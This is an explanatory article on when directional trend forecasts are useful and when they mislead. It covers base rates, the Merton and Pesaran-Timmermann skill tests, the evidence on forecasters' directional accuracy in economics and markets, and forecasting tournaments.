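# When directional trend forecasts are enough to act on and when they mislead

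## What does a directional forecast say, and what does it leave out?

A directional forecast is a prediction that a quantity will rise or fall, without specifying by how much or by when. "Demand for hospital care will grow" and "interest rates will fall" are examples. Some forecasters include a third possibility, that the quantity will stay about the same. Investors, doctors, climate scientists and central bankers all use them, and Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, point out that economic decisions often rest on directional forecasts.

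A fuller forecast would also give the size of the change and the date when the change reaches the level that matters for a decision. That date may be long after the change begins. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2031 has a horizon of five years.

### One clinic and a hundred futures

A hypothetical dialysis clinic gave 10,000 treatments in 2026 and can give at most 11,900 a year with its present rooms and staff. The manager predicts that demand will rise. The accountant predicts that it will rise 20% and, when asked for a date, adds that this will happen by 2031. The architect predicts that it will pass capacity in 2031.

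All three people may hold the same view of the future, even though their statements look like separate opinions. Suppose they agree on the hundred equally likely paths below, which are straight lines to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Paths out of 100 | Change in treatments per year | Treatments in 2031 | First year above 11,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −100 | 9,500 | never |
| 20 | +100 | 10,500 | 2046 |
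| 20 | +250 | 11,250 | 2034 |
| 20 | +400 | 12,000 | 2031 |
| 20 | +500 | 12,500 | 2030 |
| 15 | +1,000 | 15,000 | 2028 |

Statisticians call this a probability distribution over paths, meaning a list of possible futures with a probability for each. The manager took one fact from it, that demand rises on 95 of the 100 paths. The accountant took the median, or middle value, of the 100 figures for 2031, which is 12,000, or 20% above today. The architect took the median of the dates in the last column, counting "never" as the latest, and got 2031.

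Percentiles apply the same idea to points other than the middle. A tenth of the outcomes fall at or below the 10th percentile, and nine tenths fall at or below the 90th. For demand in 2031, those percentiles are 10,500 and 15,000, a rise of 5% to 50%. For the date, they are 2028 and 2046. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, calls a range like this a prediction interval and warns that a single number given alone conveys "an illusion of certainty". The architect's 2031 is a valid median, but it is the wrong year on 80 of the hundred paths, whereas the manager is wrong on five.

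The manager's forecast is much safer but contains less information. Anyone who has the whole distribution can derive every other type of forecast from it, according to the documentation of aeon, a software library for time series. But nobody can derive the whole distribution from a directional forecast. If every yearly change in the table were a tenth as large, demand would still rise on 95 paths and the manager's forecast would be the same, but the earliest year in which any path passes capacity would be 2046 instead of 2028. A builder who has heard only that demand will rise cannot tell which of these situations to expect.

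A forecast can be closer to the actual figure than another and still get the direction wrong. If demand rises to 10,100 next year, a forecast of 9,950 is off by 150 but wrongly predicts a fall, while a forecast of 10,400 is off by 300 but correctly predicts a rise. The economist Steve Cook uses a similar example to show that small errors and correct directions need not go together. Which forecast is better depends on how it will be used.

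Forecasts of hospital demand have the same three parts. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* (Leuchter, Delarmente and colleagues, 2025) projected what an ageing population would do to American hospitals if nothing else changed. The direction is up. The size is a rise in yearly hospital stays from about 36.2 million in 2025 to 40.2 million in 2035, or 11%. The date is around 2032, when adult beds would be 85% full, a level that some experts regard as a national shortage. The date is by far the most fragile of the three, because it depends on the supply of beds as well as the number of patients. Occupancy had already risen from about 64% before the pandemic to 75% after it because hospitals had 16% fewer staffed beds, while the average daily number of patients was almost the same. Leuchter and colleagues also found that 10% more staffed beds, or 10%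 fewer admissions per head, would offset the effect of ageing over the decade, so beds would not become 85% full around 2032.

### Claims that can hardly lose

The clinic manager's forecast is very hard to prove wrong because it sets no deadline and no minimum change that counts as a rise. If demand is flat in 2027, or falls for three years, the manager can reply that the rise is still to come. If demand goes up by eleven treatments in 2034, the manager can claim to have been right.

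A warning about American inflation shows how long people can defend a directional forecast. In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers addressed an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, opposing its plan to push interest rates down by buying bonds on a large scale. The purchases, Asness, Boskin and colleagues wrote, "risk currency debasement and inflation". They gave no amount and no year. By 2014 inflation was still low, and Bloomberg News reporters interviewed nine of the signers for *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). Everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson referred the reporters to an earlier blog post: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said, "The clever thing forecasters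 do is never give a number and a date."

Consumer prices later rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the largest such rise since 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 9.1 percent over the year ended June 2022* (2022). That autumn, The New York Sun's editorial *Paul Singer's Warning of Hyperinflation* (2022) counted this in the signers' favour, since inflation had "eventually" arrived. (Two of the signers had owned the paper and a third was married to its editor, as the editorial disclosed.) The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2022) observed that the inflation feared when the Fed was buying bonds had not come at the time. He attributed the inflation of 2022 mainly to broken supply chains, the war in Ukraine and above all the Biden administration's stimulus spending. The letter's wording can't settle this disagreement, because it fits a price rise in 2011 and one in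 2022 equally well.

Cliff Asness, one of the signers, defended them in RealClearMarkets' *The Inflation Imputation* (2014), arguing that they had warned of a risk and had not made a prediction. He is right that the two are different. Someone who puts the chance of a flood at one in five has made no mistake if the river stays low. Asness also held that people who warn of a risk should admit it when the risk does not materialise. But readers need a date to know when that has happened. They also need a probability to judge how seriously to take the warning, and the word "risk" does not give one.

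Words like these can hide wide disagreement about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked each member of the team what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner tell the story in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, quoted in Econlib (2015). They also call a forecast without a time frame "absurd", though they think most people who make one are honest. The speaker and audience share a rough idea of the period, so it goes unstated and is forgotten years later.

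Others leave the date out on purpose. In *Never put a number and a date in the same sentence*, Popik traces that adage through decades of American politics. One governor told department heads to follow it so that no one could hold them to a result.

### A deadline and a threshold

The manager's forecast needs both a deadline and a threshold that the change must reach. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of old predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes one from 1964 that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That prediction has dates, but "wide access" might mean thousands of people or billions, so the prediction could come true in quite different decades. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion, gives both a date and an amount.

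*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an ongoing benchmark of forecasts by people and AI models. It generates questions automatically from public data, using templates such as whether the number of protests in Niger will "increase by at least 10%" over this month's value by a given day. Each question of this type has eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years away. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) expresses the task as estimating $P(Y(r) > v)$, where $Y(r)$ is the value on the later date $r$ and $v$ is the value to beat.

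Applied to the clinic, the method splits "it will rise" into several forecasts with different probabilities. The chance of any rise by 2031 is 95%, the chance of a rise of at least 10% is 75%, and the chance of a rise of at least 25% is 35%. The chance of a rise of at least 10% by 2028 is also 35%.

Such claims can also be scored. Karger and colleagues use the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecaster's probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 75% probability to the 10% rise by 2031 would score 0.0625 if the rise happened and 0.5625 if it did not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

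### Two benchmarks

A good score may mean little if the questions were easy. Open Philanthropy's example is a forecast that world population will be above five billion in ten years. Forecasters therefore compare their scores with those of simple rules that need no insight.

The no-change forecast is that the future will be like today, with 10,000 treatments in 2027 and 10,000 in 2031. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, cites research across several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no better than the no-change forecast. It recommends trying simple rules like this one first.

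Trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. If the clinic gave 8,500 treatments in 2021, it has been adding 300 a year, and the rule gives 11,500 for 2031. Because demand has been rising, this benchmark already predicts an increase, so a forecast that demand "will rise" gives the manager no further information. For the same reason, the hit rate, which is the share of directional forecasts that had the right sign, is not proof of skill by itself.

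### From a forecast to a decision

*Choice under uncertainty* argues that a forecast is not a plan. Its example is a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, give or take about 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so running out costs far more than having some left over. Because of these costs, the baker does best to make about 618 bagels, even though the forecast is still 500.

That sum relies on expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. On the median path, the clinic leaves 100 patients untreated in 2031. The expected number is 605, because the clinic falls short by 3,100 on the 15 steepest paths. A planner who looks only at the median therefore misses most of the expected shortfall.

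Lead time, the time between deciding to prepare and being ready, also matters. If a new treatment wing takes three years, having it ready by the architect's date of 2031 requires a decision by 2028. On the steepest paths, demand passes capacity in 2028, so even a decision today would come too late. Lead times also determine which forecast horizon is useful. *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* distinguishes the weeks to months that matter for staff schedules from the much longer horizon that national building plans need.

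Whether the clinic can reverse its decision also matters. It can end an evening shift with temporary nurses within weeks at little cost. Building the wing is irreversible, or nearly so, because if demand never comes, the clinic will have already spent the money and will be left with the building.

### Why people settle for the direction

One reason to forecast only "up" or "down" is that experts who would never agree on a number will often agree on a direction. In the table, the dates differ by decades across the hundred paths, but 95 of the paths have the same sign. Climate science has a formal version of this. To plot how much of the world's land will see its yearly rainfall change as the planet warms, the IPCC's *Future emergence of anthropogenic signal at regional scale* treats a change as robust when at least 36 of 45 climate models project the same sign and at least 30 of them also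 show a change that stands out from natural variation. The size of the change can differ from model to model.

Often, too, people know only the direction. Governments and institutes around the world regularly survey companies and households about the economy, and the United Nations' *Handbook on Economic Tendency Surveys* (2015) explains that these surveys generally ask for qualitative answers instead of amounts. Such answers are still useful as early warnings of a turn in the economy. Geoffrey Wood, another signer of the 2010 letter, told Bloomberg News that timing is "close to totally unpredictable". If that is right about inflation, a forecaster who names a year is claiming more precision than anyone has, and it is more honest to leave the date out. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for the extreme case, in which nobody knows the probabilities or the parties cannot agree on them.

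The vague forecast may be honest and still be useless to the person who has to decide about the wing. The remaining questions are how much better people are than the benchmarks at predicting direction, and which decisions can be made from a correct direction alone, without a size or a date.

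## How is skill at calling the direction measured, and who has it?

### The trap of the hit rate

Suppose a share index rises in 70 of 100 months and falls in 30. One forecaster says "up" every month. A second forecaster sometimes says "down", and correctly calls 56 of the 70 rises and 15 of the 30 falls.

| Forecaster | Rises called (of 70) | Falls called (of 30) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
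| Selective | 56 | 15 | 71% |

The two forecasters have nearly the same hit rate, but only the second one's calls are informative. The first forecaster's 70% is the base rate, meaning how often the index rises anyway. Directional skill is success beyond what the base rate alone would produce. The selective forecaster said "up" 71 times, and the index then rose 56 times, or 79%. After the 29 "down" calls, it rose 14 times, or 48%. A "down" call from this forecaster therefore lowers the estimated chance of a rise from 70% to about 48%.

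Cheung ran into this problem while adapting TimesFM, a Google model pretrained on many time series, to predict share prices. An early version seemed to call the direction correctly about 80% of the time, but later versions dropped towards 50%. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) questioned the 80% figure instead of trying to recover the lost accuracy. It came from only about 45 test cases in a rising market. On a full set of shares that the model had not seen in training, it called the direction about six months ahead correctly 62.6% of the time, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time.

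Cheung's broader test on the NASDAQ-100 and S&P 500 found no reliable advantage over always predicting "up" at any forecast horizon from two to 128 trading days. At 128 days, there were too few separate six-month periods to show whether an advantage existed. The test also used only companies that are in the indices today, which leaves out many that failed and so raises the base rate.

### Merton's condition

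The economist Robert Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, considered a forecaster who predicts whether stocks will beat bonds but not by how much. He showed that the forecasts can be worth paying for only if the fraction the forecaster gets right when stocks beat bonds, plus the fraction the forecaster gets right when they don't, exceeds 1. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, restated the result and built a test on it.

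For the selective forecaster the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. For "always up" it is 1 + 0 = 1. On average, someone who tosses a coin each month gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and someone who says "up" at random 80% of the time gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Guessing "up" more or less often doesn't raise the sum, because any increase in the share of rises caught is matched by an equal decrease in the share of falls caught, and vice versa.

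The reason lies in what the listener can learn. Let $a$ be the share of rises called, $b$ the share of falls called and $\pi$ the base rate. The forecaster says "up" before a fraction $a$ of the rises and, wrongly, before a fraction $1-b$ of the falls. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a rise after an "up" call is

$$P(\text{rise} \mid \text{"up"}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)}.$$

If $a + b = 1$, then $1 - b = a$, and the expression reduces to $\pi$. The forecast then leaves the listener's belief unchanged, so they have no reason to act differently and should pay nothing for it. With the selective forecaster's numbers, the expression equals 0.56/0.71, the 79% found above.

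A sum below 1 is also informative. A forecaster who is always wrong has a sum of 0 and is as useful as one who is always right, if the listener knows this and does the opposite. Henriksson and Merton doubt that such forecasters exist, because anyone with that much information would notice the pattern and reverse the calls.

A sum above 1 doesn't guarantee that a particular listener will act differently. Someone who would sell shares only if the chance of a rise fell below 40% can ignore the selective forecaster, because the chance is still 48% after a "down" call.

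### Could it be luck?

A sum of 1.3 over 100 months might still be luck. Henriksson and Merton's test takes the number of falls (30) and the number of "down" calls (29) as given. If the calls were unrelated to the outcomes, they would be like 29 months drawn at random, and on average 8.7 of those would be falls. The selective forecaster caught 15. The chance of catching 15 or more by luck is about 0.3%.

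Economists more often use a test that Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published in 1992. It compares the hit rate with the one that the same forecaster would get if the calls and the outcomes were unrelated. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library, gives the formula. In simpler symbols it is

$$S_n = \frac{h - h_0}{\sqrt{V - W}}, \qquad h_0 = \pi u + (1-\pi)(1-u),$$

$$V = \frac{h_0(1-h_0)}{n}, \qquad W = \frac{u(1-u)(2\pi-1)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)(2u-1)^2}{n}.$$

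Here $h$ is the hit rate, $\pi$ the base rate as before, $u$ the share of "up" calls and $n$ the number of periods. For the selective forecaster these are 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 and 100, and the steps are:

1. The hit rate expected without skill is $h_0 = 0.70 \times 0.71 + 0.30 \times 0.29 = 0.584$.
2. The two variance terms are $V = 0.00243$ and $W = 0.00070$, so the denominator is $\sqrt{0.00173} = 0.0416$.
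3. The statistic is $S_n = (0.71 - 0.584)/0.0416 = 3.03$.

Without skill, $S_n$ would exceed 1.64 about one time in twenty and 3.03 about one time in 800. The first step also explains why the two hit rates in the table were misleading. Someone who guessed "down" as often as the selective forecaster did would be right 58.4% of the time, so that is the benchmark for the forecaster's 71%. For the forecaster who always says "up", the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* calls the statistic undefined in such cases.

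Few forecasters have a record long enough for these tests. The same proportions over 20 periods instead of 100 would give $S_n = 1.35$, which could easily be luck, and for yearly forecasts 20 periods means 20 years. Economic data also come in runs, so ten good months in a single boom are closer to one observation than to ten, but the standard formulas count them as ten. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, confirmed by simulation that the usual tests then indicate skill far too often, and proposed corrected versions.

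### When large moves matter more than small ones

All the measures so far treat a 0.1% rise and a 10% rise the same. In 2011, Blaskowitz and Herwartz argued for success measures that use the size of the actual move as well as its sign. In the simplest version, a correct call adds the size of the move to the score and a wrong call subtracts it.

If every monthly move in the example is 1%, the selective forecaster earns 71 − 29 = 42 points and "always up" earns 70 − 30 = 40. The selective forecaster's skill is real but worth almost nothing to someone who bets the same amount on every call, because the odds after a "down" call are nearly even. If falls are 2% and rises are still 1%, the selective forecaster still earns 42 points but "always up" earns 10. The hit rates, the Merton sums and the value of $S_n$ are the same in both cases. Counting points can also identify a forecaster who is right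 about many small moves and wrong about the few large ones. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) offers a formal test for forecast users who care about the return as well as its sign.

This measure uses only the sign of the forecast, so one absurd number can't ruin a good record, as it can when analysts average squared errors. Cook's Economics Network teaching case, *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, gives an extreme example with 100 artificial observations. One forecast has a mean squared error of 11 and a Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of 0.75, while the other has a mean squared error of about 44,558 and a statistic of 10.05.

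The case also summarises Leitch and Tanner (1991), the best-known evidence that the difference matters outside the classroom. They found that the profits economic forecasts would have earned followed directional accuracy more closely than the conventional error measures. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, a 2015 simulation study, found the same for currency trades. It also found that calling the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profit. For example, a trader who borrows at 5% to hold a currency that pays 2% loses money if the currency rises by only 1%.

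Squared errors and directional accuracy seem to disagree so often in finance that many researchers treat them as unrelated. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, derived a formula that connects them. Out-of-sample $R^2$ is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the squared error of the no-change forecast on data that the forecaster had not seen. Zero means no improvement, and 1 means perfection. For the best possible forecast of the amount,

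$$R^2 = \kappa\,(2\,DA - 1)^2,$$

where $DA$ is the hit rate and $\kappa$ depends on how often extreme moves occur. Zhang estimates $\kappa$ at 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

A hit rate of 55% gives an $R^2$ of about half a percent, and one of 60% gives 2.2%. These values are small because a forecaster who is right 55% of the time and wrong 45% should predict only a tenth of the typical move, and the resulting reduction in error is proportional to the square of that tenth. According to a review that Zhang cites, hit rates in financial forecasting usually lie between 55% and 60%. At those rates, a small error in the size of the forecasts, or some bad luck, is enough to push $R^2$ below zero even though the directional calls are better than chance.

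The formula assumes that being right is independent of the size of the move. A forecaster's actual $R^2$ will be higher than the formula gives if they are right mainly about large moves, and lower if they are right mainly about small ones. Zhang checked the formula using real price histories but artificial directional calls with preset accuracy, so the check confirms the algebra but not the assumption. The formula also doesn't correct for the base rate. If prices rose 70% of the time, it would give a forecaster who always said "up" an $R^2$ of almost 9% without any skill, because the benchmark, a no-change forecast, ignores the upward drift.

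### Growth and inflation

Almost everybody who predicts that a country's economy will grow next year is right, since recessions are rare. Most researchers therefore test whether forecasters can predict if growth will speed up or slow down, which is harder. Ashiya (2006), in *Are 16-Months-Ahead Forecasts Useful?*, reviewed the earlier studies, which on the whole found that forecasters did this poorly. In the table, the OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, the IMF is the International Monetary Fund and the G7 are seven large rich economies.

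| Forecasters | Question | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 professional institutions | Will growth speed up? | Three quarters | 55% right on average |
| OECD and national institutes, 13 European countries | Will growth speed up? | One year | Half beat a rule that always gives the same answer |
| OECD, G7 | Will the economy grow? | One year | No predictive power for six of seven countries |
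| OECD, G7 | Will the economy grow? | 18 months | No predictive power for any of the seven |
| IMF, G7, 1973–94 | Will growth speed up? | One year | No skill for four of seven countries |
| OECD and IMF, G7, 1973–95 | Will growth speed up? | One year | Skill for all but Japan and Italy |

The first row is Leitch and Tanner's 1995 study. The last two rows give conflicting results for almost the same years. Ashiya points out that one study measured actual growth with figures published the following October and the other with the latest revised figures. A directional forecast can thus change from right to wrong years later, when statisticians revise the data.

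Ashiya examined 37 Japanese institutions that published two forecasts every December between the early 1980s and 2002. One was for the fiscal year ending four months later, in March, and the other was for the fiscal year after that, ending 16 months later. The four-month forecasts were right 93% of the time about whether growth was speeding up, and all 37 institutions passed the test for skill. These forecasts were easier to get right because eight months of the fiscal year had already passed.

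At 16 months, comparing the forecast with the latest actual growth rate gave a hit rate of 60%. Only three of the 37 institutions passed even a lenient test with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, about as many as would pass by luck. But when Ashiya compared each institution's 16-month forecast with its own four-month forecast, the hit rate was 75%, and 33 of the 37 passed. An institution that is too gloomy in December tends to be too gloomy about both years, so the shared error cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. Whether the 16-month forecast is higher or lower than the four-month one is therefore the better guide to direction.

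Simple rules did worse. Predicting the same direction as last year was right half the time. Always predicting that growth would return to its average for the period, about 2.4%, would have been right in 13 of 22 years on Ashiya's growth figures, though nobody knew that average in advance. The majority view of the institutions was right 77% of the time. But all 37 institutions faced the same 22 years and four business cycles, so the 33 successes amount to far fewer than 33 independent pieces of evidence.

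Thai data show a similar pattern. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, scored one-year-ahead growth forecasts by three public bodies between 2001 and 2021. Their index is 0 for random guessing or for always giving the same answer, and 1 for a perfect record in a balanced sample. They scored the forecasts first on direction alone, then also required actual growth to be within half a percentage point of the forecast, a band that one of the three bodies uses.

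| Growth forecasts | Right direction | Right direction and within 0.5 points | Skill index, direction only | Skill index with the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Thailand | 18 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Fiscal Policy Office | 14 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| National Economic and Social Development Council | 15 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

On direction, the Bank of Thailand's Merton sum is about 1.72, because it correctly called nine of ten accelerations and nine of eleven slowdowns. Some of these calls were probably easy, since Thai growth changed by as much as ten points from one year to the next and a rebound after a slump is not hard to foresee. The band is also strict for such a volatile economy, but a much wider one, about 4.5 points for growth, did not change the growth scores. The drop in the last column therefore means that the three bodies often knew which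 way growth would move but seldom knew how far.

For inflation, the three bodies scored between 0.33 and 0.56 on direction. With the band, only the Fiscal Policy Office still had a respectable score, 0.32. These results are better than the older record. According to Ashiya's review, two studies found that inflation forecasts were not useful for predicting direction, and a third found that the IMF's one-year-ahead price forecasts were valuable for only two of the G7 countries.

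Surveys that ask experts only for a direction can also predict it well. In *Forecast Evaluation in Macroeconomics and International Finance*, Bespalova (2018) got accurate directional forecasts for the United States from a qualitative survey after choosing the best cut-off between "up" and "down" answers.

### Company earnings

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with professional share analysts. The model was given 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 randomly chosen American firms and asked to forecast earnings per share one year ahead. Its forecasts implied the right direction 49.3% of the time, and when asked outright for the direction, it was correct 47.7% of the time. The analysts were right 71.1% of the time.

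An earlier paper by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev found that language models beat analysts at this task, but Li and colleagues could not replicate that result. They suggest the results differ because of the sample, the period, and the risk that a model has already seen the outcomes in its training data. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 perform.

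Like the hit rates at the start of this section, the analysts' 71% comes without a base rate. If earnings rose in about 70% of cases, an analyst who always predicted a rise would have done about as well. The gap between the analysts and the model is real, but it could mean that the analysts knew more or merely that the model predicted too many falls.

### Interest rates, currencies and shares

Forecasters have the worst record at calling the direction of traded prices. Ashiya cites a study in which 11 of 86 forecasters of long-term interest rates did better than chance one year ahead, on a test that a forecaster with no skill would pass one time in ten. About eight or nine would be expected to pass by luck alone. Another study he cites found little ability to call the direction of exchange rates three months ahead.

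Newer technology hasn't obviously helped. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) covers nine kinds of neural network on cryptocurrencies, currencies and share indices. Their average hit rates for the next price change were all between 49.6% and 50.9%. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, though, and might do better if trained directly on the sign of the change.

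The largest public contest of this kind was M6, the sixth in a series of competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started. It ran for a year from March 2022 and covered 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, teams submitted a portfolio of these assets and the probability that each asset's return would land in each fifth of the ranking. Exactly 20 of the 100 assets land in each fifth whatever happens, so the forecasting task did not depend on whether the market as a whole rose. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth, and the investment benchmark held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

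*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the 163 teams that competed from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark and 11 (6.7%) beat both. That last figure is the share expected if the two results were unrelated (23.3% × 28.8% = 6.7%). A team's rank in one contest explained only about a tenth of the variation in ranks in the other.

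One likely reason is that the forecasting score rewarded knowing how far a share would move as well as in which direction. A volatile share is more likely than a calm one to finish in the top fifth, and also in the bottom fifth, so a team that knew only which shares were volatile could beat the forecasting benchmark without knowing which ones to buy. Three teams beat that benchmark in all 12 rounds, which is very hard to do by luck, but no team beat the investment benchmark in all 12. Makridakis and colleagues warn that one year is too short to separate skill from luck in investing. Many teams also lost interest, and only 26 of the 163 made a new submission every time.

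### How far ahead the skill reaches

Forecasters show the clearest directional skill in calling whether economic growth will speed up or slow down, and they do this best for a year already under way. They probably have some skill for the following year, but it varies by country and institution. The three-quarter-ahead average of 55% and the Japanese figure of 75% are both believable, because the forecasters, the periods and the ways of reading the forecasts differ. The one study of the G7 found no skill at 18 months. Outside Thailand, the direction of inflation looks harder to forecast than that of growth. Analysts may have skill at calling the direction of company earnings a year ahead, but a hit rate can't establish this without a base rate.

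There is little evidence that forecasters can call the direction of share prices, exchange rates or long-term interest rates better than the base rate at any horizon from days to a year. Economists who believe in efficient markets would expect this, because if many people could tell that a share was about to rise, they would buy it now and the price would already be higher. Trading doesn't remove predictable changes in next year's growth rate in the same way.

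The direction can still be useful even when forecasters show no skill at calling it. Most shares in Cheung's data rose over six months, and an investor could have acted on that without a forecaster or a model. Forecasters of politics and technology face different questions, often without a base rate, and forecasting tournaments have tested them separately.

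## What do forecasting tournaments show about direction, size and date?

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same list of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Every question has a deadline and a rule for what counts as a "yes", so a forecaster who misses can't say the event is still to come, as the signers of the 2010 inflation letter could.

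### More, less or the same

Philip Tetlock ran an early tournament between 1987 and 2003 and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists in politics and economics made 28,000 predictions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. In one example from Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a government could lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. In another, economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The election question calls for a directional forecast with a middle option, while the growth question calls for a rough size. Both have a date, since most of the questions ran for one, three or five years.

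The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, and they barely beat a guesser who gives each outcome a 33% chance. They also beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Simple rules that predict more of the same usually beat the experts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that trend extrapolations fitted to each case beat all the humans, and that more elaborate statistical models did better still. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the better group of experts sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much.

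One cause of the poor scores was that people gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, a bias LeCompte notes in the review *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts showed this bias more than well-educated people from other fields did.

That error can hide real knowledge of the direction. Suppose that, by the deadline, things have stayed the same in half the cases, improved in a quarter and got worse in a quarter. One simple score for a forecast is the sum of the squared errors on the three outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The third forecaster in the table below always puts 60% on one direction, 20% on "same" and 20% on the opposite direction. Whenever things change, they change in the direction this forecaster favoured.

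| Forecaster | Probability of "same" | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each outcome a third | 33% | 0.667 |
| Gives the base rates | 50% | 0.625 |
| Always right about the direction, but expects too much change | 20% | 0.640 |

The third forecaster scores a very good 0.24 when a change comes and a very poor 1.04 when nothing happens. The average is only slightly better than guessing and worse than quoting the base rates. Tetlock's experts may therefore have scored near chance because they knew the direction of change but expected it too soon. Experts with no idea of the direction could also have scored near chance, and we can't tell the two cases apart from a single score for all three outcomes.

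Many of the experts interpreted their failed forecasts favourably. LeCompte lists seven defences they used, including "the forecast was right, but at the wrong time". Tetlock had sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and doubt them all. Hedgehogs predicted more change and scored worse. To test how much of the gap the experts' excuses could account for, Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses. This closed some of the gap, but only implausibly generous credit closed all of it.

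The excuses also slowed learning, because an expert who believes that an event is merely late has little reason to change their view. When events went against them, the hedgehogs shifted their views by 19% of the amount that Bayes's rule requires, and the foxes by 59%.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, mentions that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was too hard on experts. Caplan's objection has some merit, because a guesser who assigns equal odds to three sensible outcomes benefits from the knowledge of whoever chose those outcomes.

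### Three months or six?

If experts tend to expect change too soon, we should also ask whether forecasters take the deadline into account at all. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested this. It was one of five university teams in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes more than a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers about over 500 events. Most questions covered periods of a month to a year. Each year the researchers named the best 2% of the volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

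The volunteers as a whole were good at picking the right side of a yes-or-no question. Kokotajlo reports that their estimates were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, against 47% for guessing. When Mellers and colleagues pooled the forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with good records, the pooled forecasts were on the right side 86% of the time. These hit rates come without a base rate, though, and always betting on the status quo might have done far better than 47%.

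The researchers ran a sharper test with questions about the Syrian civil war. They asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and asked a separate group about six months. Tetlock and Gardner report the answers in *Superforecasting*. The last column of the table gives the six-month figure calculated by assuming the same risk in the second three months as in the first.

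| Forecasters | Fall within three months | Fall within six months | Six months at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The calculation uses the formula for risk that builds up over time. If the chance in one period is $f$, the chance that the event happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1 - (1-f)^T.$$

If the risk stayed constant, ordinary forecasters' 40% chance that the regime would fall within three months implied a chance of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ within six, and superforecasters' 15% implied $1 - 0.85^2 = 0.28$. A forecaster who thought the regime would be much safer after the first three months could reasonably give a six-month figure below 28%. But the ordinary forecasters' 40% for three months and 41% for six make sense together only if the regime was in great danger for the first three months and in almost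 none for the next three, which hardly anyone can have believed.

Syria was an extreme case. On other questions the ordinary forecasters did raise their estimates for longer windows, though by too little.

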